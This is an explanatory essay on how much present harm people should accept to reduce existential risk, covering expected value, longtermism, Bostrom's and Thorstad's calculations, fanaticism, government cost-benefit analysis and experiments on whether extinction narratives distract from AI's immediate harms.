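# Existential risk and present harm: how much cost to accept, and how to act

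## What are existential risk and present harm, and how can they be traded against each other?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Writers on the subject worry most about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Lowering any of these risks imposes burdens, and much of the burden falls on people alive now. Present harm is the loss, danger or wrong those people suffer, including when benefits reach them too late. For example, a government that holds back a powerful technology also holds back the cures it might have brought, and one that bans the technology has to police the ban. Anyone who takes extinction seriously has to decide how much present harm to accept to lower the risk.

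AI has made the decision a practical one. Some researchers want a pause, which would halt the development or deployment of more capable systems rather than just slow it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Opponents answer that people will die waiting for help AI could have given them, or that waiting is itself dangerous, so people on both sides can claim to care about humanity's survival.

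### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Human extinction is the most obvious existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will one day stop supporting life, so only early extinction counts as a catastrophe. She also includes outcomes that people survive, because they could destroy about as much value as extinction would. For example, a nuclear war might leave a remnant at subsistence level, with no technological civilisation ever emerging again, or an oppressive government might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world.

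A measure that lowers one existential risk can raise another, so the choice is not always just between safety and present harm. For example, a surveillance system strong enough to stop anyone, anywhere, from building a dangerous technology could also be used to maintain a permanent dictatorship, which is itself an existential risk.

### Weighing a certain cost against an uncertain disaster

The standard way to compare a harm now with a disaster that may never come is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5 to her, getting wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 for certain. Leaving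 it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three values were instead 4, 2 and 8, leaving it would have an expected value of 4.4 and taking it 4, so she should leave it, even though the chance of rain and her ranking of the outcomes are the same.

Two people may agree that safe AI soon would be best, safe AI late second best and extinction worst, and they may also agree on every probability. They can still disagree about whether to pause AI development, because one thinks a delay would be a small loss and the other thinks it would be a large one.

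In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs the dangers of AI against the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day, which add up to about 62 million a year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, and that pausing its development for a year would make it less likely to kill everyone. With roughly 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of that risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Counting only lives, the pause therefore saves more than it loses if it lowers the risk by at least 0.8 percentage points. No one knows whether a one-year pause could do that, but if AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough.

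The sum also leaves out everyone who has not been born. Whether that is a mistake depends on a dispute in ethics. On a person-affecting view, the worth of an outcome depends on how it affects people who exist anyway. Jan Narveson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, expressed this view by saying that we favour "making people happy" but are "neutral" about "making happy people". On an impersonal view, the welfare of people who may or may not come to exist counts too. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, nobody has lost anything on the person-affecting view, but the world has missed some good on the impersonal view.

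Extinction by catastrophe would kill everyone alive, which is terrible on both the person-affecting and the impersonal view. On the impersonal view, the loss of all later generations makes it worse. The case for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, rests in large part on how many people could live in the future. Some longtermists think that number is large enough to outweigh almost any present cost. Greaves observes that it is less clear what a person-affecting view implies about extinction itself.

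Both views have implications that are hard to accept. Suppose a generation uses up its resources and leaves its distant descendants poor. A policy of conservation would have changed who met whom and when they conceived, so those particular descendants would never have existed, and on a strict person-affecting view nobody has a complaint. On the simplest impersonal view, which adds up everyone's welfare, an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes.

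A person can also accept the arithmetic and still refuse the gamble because of risk aversion, which means giving less weight to further gains the more one already has, so that a gamble needs better odds to be worth taking. Bostrom imagines a coin toss in which heads doubles your remaining lifespan and tails kills you at once. The expected number of years is the same whether you toss or not, but few people would toss, and he thinks they might still refuse if heads added an extra year. The decades they already expect matter more to them than the additional ones. Daniel Bernoulli made the same point about money in 1738, arguing that a rich man, but not a poor man, could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000.

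Expected value theory can accommodate this kind of caution if value is measured by how much a gain matters, not in years or ducats. It may not account for all reasonable caution, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that all rational preferences fit the theory.

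### Danger that builds up and danger met once

Waiting carries its own risk, which can be measured by the hazard, the probability per unit of time that a death or catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A small hazard becomes a large risk if it lasts. At a constant 1 per cent a year, humanity's chance of getting through a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent.

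A state risk is danger that builds up the longer a condition lasts. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives the example of an asteroid strike. If nobody can deflect asteroids, a strike by 2030 is more likely than a strike by 2029. A transition risk, or "step risk," is a one-time danger from moving to a new condition. Someone with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery faces both. Each month without surgery adds to the danger from the disease, while the danger of the operation comes all at once.

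Bostrom uses this patient as his model for the decision about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The value of waiting depends on the kind of risk. A state risk always gives some reason to get out sooner. Delaying a transition helps if it makes the passage safer, as when a better surgeon is on the way, and otherwise only gains more time beforehand. The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest transition risk. But people also face state risks, such as war and disease, while they wait for AI, so an argument about timing has to account for both kinds of risk.

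The comparison fits less well on consent, because a heart patient decides about her own body, while a company that launches a superintelligence decides for everybody.

### Four kinds of present harm

When a donor pays for research on pandemic defences instead of malaria nets, some children who would have slept under those nets will die. This is neglect, because money and attention go to one danger instead of other problems. It happens with every choice of cause, including the choice to buy the nets. The donor has taken nothing from the children, though they may well be worse off than if she had never heard of existential risk.

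Delay is different because someone holds up a benefit that others were ready to supply. If a pause puts off a cure from March to December, the patients who die in between die because of the pause, even if there were good reasons for it. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is an upper limit on deaths from delay. The true figure depends on which deaths AI could prevent and how fast a treatment could pass its trials and reach patients.

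An imposed danger is a risk that people did not choose. Bostrom reports that critics of AI development consider it wildly irresponsible to expose the whole species to even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation. They object partly to the size of the risk, but part of their complaint would remain at 1 in 1,000, because the people at risk never agreed to it and most will have no say. Supporters of a pause could face a similar complaint if the pause keeps people exposed to another danger that AI would have removed, although that danger already existed and nobody created it.

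The remaining kind is coercion and direct wrongdoing. A state might read private messages to find forbidden research, or a saboteur might kill an engineer. Someone inflicts these harms on purpose, and many people believe that a moral constraint forbids at least the worst of them. A moral constraint is a rule against certain acts, such as killing the innocent, that holds even when breaking it would do more good.

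A person can consistently accept one of these harms and reject the others, because they differ in whether the people affected consent, whether anyone's rights are violated, and whether harm is done or only not prevented. For example, someone can give all her money to pandemic defence and oppose any halt to research. Someone else can support a pause that a parliament has voted for and reject both mass surveillance and violence.

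Linking them requires a further premise, that only the total of good and bad matters, so that a death from neglect is exactly as bad as a murder. Someone who accepts this premise has to weigh all four against each other and, if the stakes are high enough, could end up favouring any of them. Even then, they must count the side effects. Bostrom lists radicalised and violent supporters among the ways a campaign for a pause could go wrong. Still, critics who fear that concern about extinction leads to atrocity have a real objection to that premise, and a much weaker one to the concern itself.

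### How the same fear leads to opposite choices

Two people might agree that advanced AI, if built today, would have a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity, and both might care more about avoiding that than about anything else. One supports a pause. She sees AI as a transition risk that preparation can reduce, and she thinks the world is fairly safe in the meantime. The downside she accepts is mostly delay, with some coercion if the pause needs enforcing.

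The other wants to go ahead. He may think that the world without AI is itself unsafe. In Bostrom's view, aligned superintelligence (superintelligence that reliably acts as people intend) could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. If those dangers amount to a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, the risk over twenty years of waiting is nearly 10 per cent, about the same as the risk from the AI he is waiting to make safe. Or he may think that a less careful developer will build the system next year regardless. In that case his own restraint does not remove the danger, and he may lower it by building the system first. But every developer can make this second argument. If each believes it is the careful one, all of them hurry, which can make every system more dangerous.

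In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue more generally that concern for long-term survival should typically favour faster technological development. If the risk of existential catastrophe depends on the level of technology and eventually falls towards zero, humanity has to pass through a dangerous period, and faster development shortens it. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving a fifty-year period and about a 78 per cent chance of surviving one of twenty-five years.

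Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result gives only limited support for speeding up AI in particular. It assumes that all the relevant technologies, defensive and dangerous, speed up together, and they note that it does not cover speeding up only some of them. It also concerns state risk. If the danger instead comes from a single experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, running it earlier does not change that chance, and never running it avoids the danger.

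So the supporter of the pause and her opponent may care equally about extinction. They disagree about how dangerous the world is without AI, how much safer AI would become with time, and what rivals would do. A person can also accept the risk of catastrophe for reasons that have little to do with humanity's long-term survival. Bostrom does this when he counts only people alive today and weighs the risk against the much longer lives they might gain.

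### Whether people do accept more harm, and whether they should

Whether focusing on existential risk makes people accept more present harm is a question for psychology, and answering it takes surveys and experiments. Each kind of harm needs to be studied separately, because thinking about extinction may make someone more patient about delay without making them more willing to excuse violence. A correlation would not show that the focus causes the tolerance, since people who already tolerate hard trade-offs may be more drawn to the subject.

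Whether people should accept more harm is a question for ethics and decision theory, and no survey can answer it. Expected utility theory, for example, uses expected value with outcomes measured by how strongly people prefer them. It makes faulty predictions about many real decisions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these failures do not settle whether people ought to decide by it. People who worry about extinction might likewise accept more harm, or less, than the best argument supports.

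The psychological answer can still affect the ethical one, because a campaign's effects on its audience are among its consequences. If campaigns about extinction made people indifferent to those suffering now, an organisation planning one would have to count that indifference as a harm, even if all the campaign's claims were true.

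## Does the size of the future make any present cost worth paying?

On an impersonal view, the loss from extinction includes every life that would have come later, so its size depends on how many there could be. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) roughly estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of space that includes our galaxy, has ten trillion (10¹³) stars, and supposes that each could support ten billion people. If humanity is ever going to settle them, each second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives. With simulated people running on computers, the figure rises to about 10²⁹ a second.

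Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians, who want as much total welfare as possible, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technological progress, even though the count seems to favor the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically affect lasts years or decades. If a good future would run for a billion years, raising the chance of getting it by one percentage point is worth ten million years of it. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of ten million years to cut existential risk by one point, although everyone now alive would die long before the delay ended. The EA Forum's entry on *astronomical waste* uses that term for the loss from delay and "astronomical stakes" for the much larger loss from failure.

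Bostrom returned to the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He assumed, conservatively in his view, that humanity never leaves Earth and that a billion people live here at any one time for another billion years. That is 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation.

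So by Bostrom's calculation, a change in risk far too small for anyone to detect is worth a hundred million lives. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this calculation in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He also cites a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that malaria nets save a life for about $5,000. At that price, Bostrom's calculation would justify giving up half a trillion dollars' worth of nets to reduce existential risk by 10⁻⁸.

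### Neglect, atrocity and the replies

In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), the philosopher Émile Torres imagines two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that very slightly raises the chance that 10¹⁴ people will one day exist. On figures from Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, the buttons are worth the same, because raising the chance of 10¹⁴ lives by 10⁻⁸ adds a million expected lives. Torres hopes that no reader would choose between them by tossing a coin.

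Torres accuses longtermism of neglect, because if only the far future matters much, climate change could kill billions and still count as a minor setback, provided that civilisation recovered. Torres also claims that longtermism "contains all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe", since people who think the stakes are cosmic may use extraordinary means against anyone in their way.

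Peter Singer, whose arguments for helping the poor inspired the effective altruism movement, has made a milder complaint. Bostrom had warned donors against wasting money on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". In a 2015 book that Torres quotes, Singer called this "harsh language" for gifts to the global poor.

In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach also worry about neglect, and they ask who would make the sacrifices and who would decide. They imagine a billionaire whose technology does some harm now and might wipe out humanity later. He could pay to promote thinkers who discuss the distant danger, so that governments leave the present harm alone. Kaspersen and Wallach think something like this is happening with AI, and they point out that institutes studying its existential risks get much of their money from billionaires who are building it.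 The funding gives those billionaires an opportunity to distract people from present harm, but the essay doesn't measure whether the public does lose interest in that harm.

Avital Balwit answered Torres on the EA Forum in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021), objecting first to how Torres quotes Bostrom. Torres quotes him as ranking existential risk reduction first through fourth on a list of priorities, but omits the opening words of his sentence, "For standard utilitarians". Balwit says Bostrom is not even a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results. Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a global collapse as "a small misstep for mankind" without the next sentence, in which he suggests viewing collapse and extinction alike as "unimaginably bad". These corrections clarify what Bostrom believes, but a standard utilitarian would still have the four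 priorities Torres reported.

Balwit answers the charge of neglect by arguing that longtermists are deciding where a little extra money should go, not how to spend the whole world's budget. She estimates that longtermist causes receive roughly $200 million a year, while climate change receives $5–9 billion a year from philanthropists and hundreds of billions from governments and business. A donor can give her next dollar to pandemic defence and still think society should spend far more on the climate.

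This is a good defence of what longtermists were doing in 2021, but it sets no limit on what they should do if they controlled more money. Bostrom's calculation would justify moving the second $200 billion for the same reason as the first $200 million, until more spending no longer reduced the risk.

On atrocity, Balwit says that longtermists are unusually careful people who donate to charity, often avoid meat and write at length about why nobody should cause harm for a good end. She adds that they take moral uncertainty seriously, so they distrust extreme acts that only one moral theory supports. This is some reason to trust the people she describes, but nothing in the multiplication forbids killing. Anyone who wants a firm prohibition has to add a moral constraint to it. Balwit cut a draft section on surveillance and pre-emptive war for length, so her published reply leaves those policies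 largely undefended.

A utilitarian has one more defence. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, an assassination or a war that raises existential risk by 10⁻⁸ loses a hundred million expected lives, as many as an equal reduction in risk would save. Violence can discredit a cause, provoke retaliation and destroy the cooperation that prevention needs. Nobody can estimate these effects to eight decimal places, so large stakes alone don't give anyone a reason to think that a violent plan would help. This defence is weaker than a constraint against violence, because it fails once someone feels sure of their estimate.

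### If the danger keeps coming back

Bostrom's calculation treats surviving one danger as enough to secure all 10¹⁶ future lives. But humanity would have to survive ten million centuries for all those people to live. Thorstad points out that even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long requires a risk of less than about two in a million per century. (He writes 1.6 in a million, but his formula gives 1.8.) Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 per cent.

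Thorstad explores the consequences in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Suppose every century that humanity survives is equally valuable, and every century carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. The expected number of centuries ahead is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to 4. Now suppose a great effort lowers this century's risk to 19 per cent and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The sum becomes 0.81 + 0.648 + 0.5184 and so on, or 4.05, so the effort has added 5 per cent of one century's value.

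In general, if *r* is the risk in each century, *v* the value of a century and *f* the amount taken off this century's risk, the gain is *fv*/*r*. Removing this century's risk completely therefore adds the value of exactly one century. The more dangerous the world is, the less each percentage point of prevention is worth, because the people it saves this century still have to face the next century's risk. Taking a tenth of a percentage point off a risk of 20 per cent gains 0.5 per cent of a century's value, while taking it off a risk of 0.2 per cent gains half a century's value.

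If a billion people are alive at any time and each lives a hundred years, a century holds a billion lives. On the 20 per cent assumption, reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 50 lives (10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.2), compared with Bostrom's figure of a hundred million.

Some obvious changes to the model raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent gains the equivalent of half this century's value. If all centuries are worth the same but the effort makes that cut in every century, the gain is five-ninths of this century's value. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends these models to risks that vary over time and to efforts whose effects last for different periods.

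The repair that works is to assume that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk drops and stays low. The table shows what removing a tenth of this century's 20 per cent risk would then be worth, in centuries of present value.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
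| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who both have a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. One is in danger only for the weekend, so it makes sense for her to spend heavily on surviving it. The other is in danger for a year, so she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might as well enjoy the time she has.

Thorstad doubts that the period of high risk will be short and the safety afterwards nearly complete. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and later technology will be more powerful still. Ord and others hope that humanity will become wiser and more united. But several countries already hold at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so a single world state would look after at most twenty times as many people as each of their governments does now, and the risk has to fall by a much larger factor than that. Thorstad also questions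 economic models in which richer societies buy their way to safety.

He leaves aside the possibility that matters most in the debate about AI, that a well-behaved superintelligence would end the perils by managing every other risk. Someone who believes this has reason to value safe AI enormously. Her argument for accepting almost any sacrifice to get it then depends on a forecast of what superintelligence would do, and the number of stars has no bearing on whether that forecast is right.

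Persistent risk also raises the estimated cost of saving a year of life by reducing risk. The biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by a hundredth of its size. In the most favourable of their three models, each year of life saved would cost between 12.5 cents and $5. Thorstad adds a total risk of 20 per cent a century and assumes that the spending reduces risk only in this century. The cost then rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with his figure of about $100 for the best global health charities.

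He also questions whether so many people will ever live. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Cutting the risk of losing 30 billion lives by 10⁻⁸ saves 300 lives in expectation. The projection is shaky because it spans many centuries of changing customs, and Thorstad leaves out digital minds. But Bostrom's assumption of a steady billion people for a billion years is no better supported.

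### Tiny chances of enormous gains

A defender of the astronomical stakes can reply that the best case dominates the calculation even for people who consider it very unlikely. Thorstad hasn't shown that a short time of perils is impossible, and the table gives 160 centuries in the best case. Someone who gives that case a probability of one in ten still expects 16 centuries from it. At one in a thousand, it contributes 0.16 of a century, which is more than the 0.1 that the same effort gains if the risk never falls.

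The reply is valid if expected value is the right guide, but it relies on fanaticism. A theory is fanatical if, for any certain good, however large, it prefers some gamble with a tiny chance of a larger one. Bostrom illustrated the problem with Pascal's mugging, a story in which an unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises to come back with a magically large reward. Suppose the man values his wallet at ten happy days and thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that the mugger is telling the truth. If the mugger promises 10¹⁷ happy days, the expected reward is a hundred happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth to the man. If the man thinks the chance is even smaller, the mugger can make up for it by promising a larger reward.

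The natural solution, ignoring all very small probabilities, leads to other mistakes. Suppose a regulator ignores any danger with less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening. If she faces 100,000 separate dangers, each with a one-in-two-million chance, she will ignore them all, even though the chance that at least one happens is about 5 per cent.

A deeper difficulty is that a series of apparent improvements can end in a gamble that will almost certainly save no one. Most people would think a 99.9 per cent chance of saving ten million lives better than the certainty of saving a million. If each further exchange also multiplies the chance by 0.999 and the lives by ten, the chance of saving anyone after 20,000 exchanges is about two in a billion. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* shows that every way of handling such a series is unattractive.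 We can accept the final gamble, turn down a huge gain at some step to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that a chain of improvements leads to something better. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* argues for accepting the gamble, because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

People can support most work on existential risk without settling this question. If a government programme lowers the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it has a one in a thousand chance of preventing extinction, and people insure their houses against less likely events. Fanaticism becomes a problem when an individual donor relies on a one in 100 million chance, or when the value comes from a very improbable future.

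A passage from Bostrom's 2013 paper, which Torres quotes, shows how detached from evidence such reasoning can become. Torres reports the premises as a 1 per cent chance of 10⁵⁴ future lives and a reduction in existential risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. Multiplying these gives 10³² lives, but Bostrom says the reduction is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His figure is too low by a factor of a trillion, and an error that large ought to matter a great deal, yet here it changes nobody's decision.

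### Whether the small claims add up

Some philosophers reject adding up benefits across people. On a non-aggregative view, we should compare individuals' claims one at a time, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one person's death. Bostrom's hundred million expected lives come from giving each of 10¹⁶ possible people an extra 10⁻⁸ chance of living. On this view, none of them has a claim nearly as strong as that of a child who will die of malaria without a net. On a person-affecting view, people who would otherwise never exist have no claim at all.

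Bostrom anticipated part of this objection. He argued that his conclusion doesn't depend on being able to add up everything good, only some significant part of it. This answers, for example, the view that diversity matters as well as numbers, but not the view that what we owe to people depends on the strength of each person's claim and never on the total.

A strict version of that view, which compares individual chances one at a time, leads to choices that few people would accept from a health ministry. Suppose a measure would lower everyone's risk of dying in a pandemic by one percentage point, and the same money could instead save one child who is otherwise certain to die. On the strict version, we should save the child, even though the measure would save 80 million lives in expectation. A milder version lets claims add up when they are similarly serious, such as one death against many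 deaths, though people dispute whether a small chance of death is serious enough to count. This version can still support large efforts to protect people alive now, while giving far less weight to the 10¹⁶.

### How much prevention the living would buy for themselves

Counting only people now alive, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, and Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ would save 80. At $5,000 a life, malaria nets would save 80 people for $400,000. At that rate, a measure that removed a full percentage point of extinction risk would match the nets if it cost $400 billion and beat them if it cost less. No one has a reliable price for a percentage point, but this calculation limits how much spending is justified. If future people are counted too, adding another trillion of them can always justify another sacrifice.

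Shulman and Thornley apply this kind of argument to public policy in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Thorstad and Jacob Barrett. They want governments to do much more about catastrophes, but they think the argument from future generations "overshoots". They say it relies on a premise that many voters reject and would require governments to impose extreme costs on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk.

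Shulman and Thornley start instead from the danger to people alive today. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at 10 per cent, of one from an engineered pandemic at 3 per cent, and of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17 per cent. That is 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk stays constant. Shulman and Thornley assume that each would kill at least 5 billion people out of a population of at most 9 billion. After allowing for deaths from other causes, they conclude that an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

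These inputs are judgements, since no catastrophe on this scale has happened. The figure for AI contributes more than the other two together, but the conclusion is fairly robust even to a large change in it. Putting the AI risk at 1 per cent instead of 10 still gives about half a per cent per decade.

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on safer roads and cleaner air. They compare a measure's cost with what its benefits are worth to the people who receive them. Suppose a government will pay up to $10 million to prevent one expected death among its citizens. A programme that lowered the risk of death by one in 10,000 for each of 340 million people would prevent 34,000 expected deaths, so it would be worth up to $340 billion. Shulman and Thornley argue that many available measures pass this kind of test. The measures they survey include prototype vaccines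 for the most dangerous families of viruses, better protective equipment and safer laboratories.

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a government following this method would lower existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. It would leave out projects that do little for anyone alive now, chiefly refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. They think the state should fund these only as much as present citizens want, and that longtermists should try to persuade citizens to want more. They ask even longtermists who believe the future is worth almost any sacrifice to commit to that limit in politics.

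## Do people who focus on existential risk in fact accept more harm?

Torres's warning that longtermists might excuse atrocities is partly a prediction about how people behave, and so is the milder complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget present problems. Researchers have tested the second more directly, mostly by asking people what worries them about AI.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

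*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans in June. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same for each group.

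Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. The figures in brackets are p-values, corrected for the large number of hypotheses. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

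| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
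| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. In Study 1 they also raised ratings of AI's capability to do immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if they distracted people from it. In Study 2, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold.

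Study 3 was larger and asked participants to rate every statement, rather than one for each type of outcome as in Study 2. It found a small change in the other direction. Based on the uncorrected p-value of 0.45, I estimate a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect probably lies between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. Slight distraction is still possible, but a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely.

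Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, even when they had just read about extinction. Similarly, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners' messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that public concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If messages about extinction don't hold people's attention, they can't draw much of it away from other issues.

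These experiments have two important limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, which is very different from spending years among people who talk about extinction every day. They also rated how serious the harms were but didn't say whether they would accept them. Someone could rate job losses nine out of ten for impact and still think they are worth accepting to avoid extinction.

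### The distraction argument

Critics who call existential risk a distraction are often worried about where institutions direct money and expertise, and which laws get passed. A survey of newspaper readers can't settle whether those worries are justified. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so the reconstruction doesn't come from a neutral party.

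In their version, the argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both.

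They cite a report that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. They think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear does, and that it also explains why people became more worried. That is plausible for most of the increase, but fear may have made a smaller contribution, since anyone who says a technology could end the world is also saying that it is powerful.

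They agree that technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but point out that tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, and usually played risks down. Wealth and power would probably have gotten AI executives attention anyway. But the critics also object to what executives do with that attention, and the comparison with tobacco doesn't address that objection.

The evidence about how companies frame the discussion is weaker. Google took Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which Swoboda and colleagues take as a sign that companies do attend to immediate harms. They also mention whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. But a company could do either of these things and still prefer to talk about distant risks in public.

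Swoboda and colleagues' best evidence concerns lawmaking. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. If fear of extinction had dominated these politicians' thinking, Newsom would more likely have signed the bill he vetoed. Still, these are only two governments, and the British government did put existential risk at the centre of its 2023 AI Safety Summit. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit naturally focuses on global dangers, just as climate summits focus more on warming than on air pollution.

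Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, which assumes that more attention to one problem means less for another. They point out that Google searches related to AI ethics have held steady or grown and that organisations working on it continue to receive funding. But they concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about an AI takeover may think this does nothing for safety.

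Some resources are also fixed, at least for a while. A researcher who spends this year on takeover scenarios can't spend it on biased hiring software, and a parliament has time for only so many bills. Steady funding for AI ethics doesn't rule out distraction, because the funding might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Researchers could test this by comparing grants, hiring and legislation in places where extinction risk became prominent at different times. Swoboda and colleagues have no such comparison, and neither do the critics they answer. The charge that extinction risk distracts institutions is therefore unproven, which is a weaker verdict than the one Hoes and Gilardi reach about individuals.

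### Caring about everyone and harming a few

Torres's graver fear is that people will inflict present harm, not just neglect it because they are distracted. A psychological questionnaire called the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale bears on this. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* because earlier research had concentrated on trolley problems. In a typical trolley problem, you can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing someone else in front of it. People with psychopathic traits are unusually willing to push, but we wouldn't expect them to give their savings to strangers. Kahane and colleagues concluded that these dilemmas measured only half of utilitarianism.

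The scale began as 94 statements, which were shown to eleven moral philosophers. A revised list of 77 was then tested on 960 people online. The final version has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five measure impartial beneficence, the idea that we should do as much good as possible for people, whoever they are and whatever we have to sacrifice. One of these is that it is wrong to keep money you don't need if it could do a great deal of good elsewhere. The other four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people to benefit a greater number. One is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it is necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Another is that a short period of political oppression is acceptable if nothing else would secure people's well-being.

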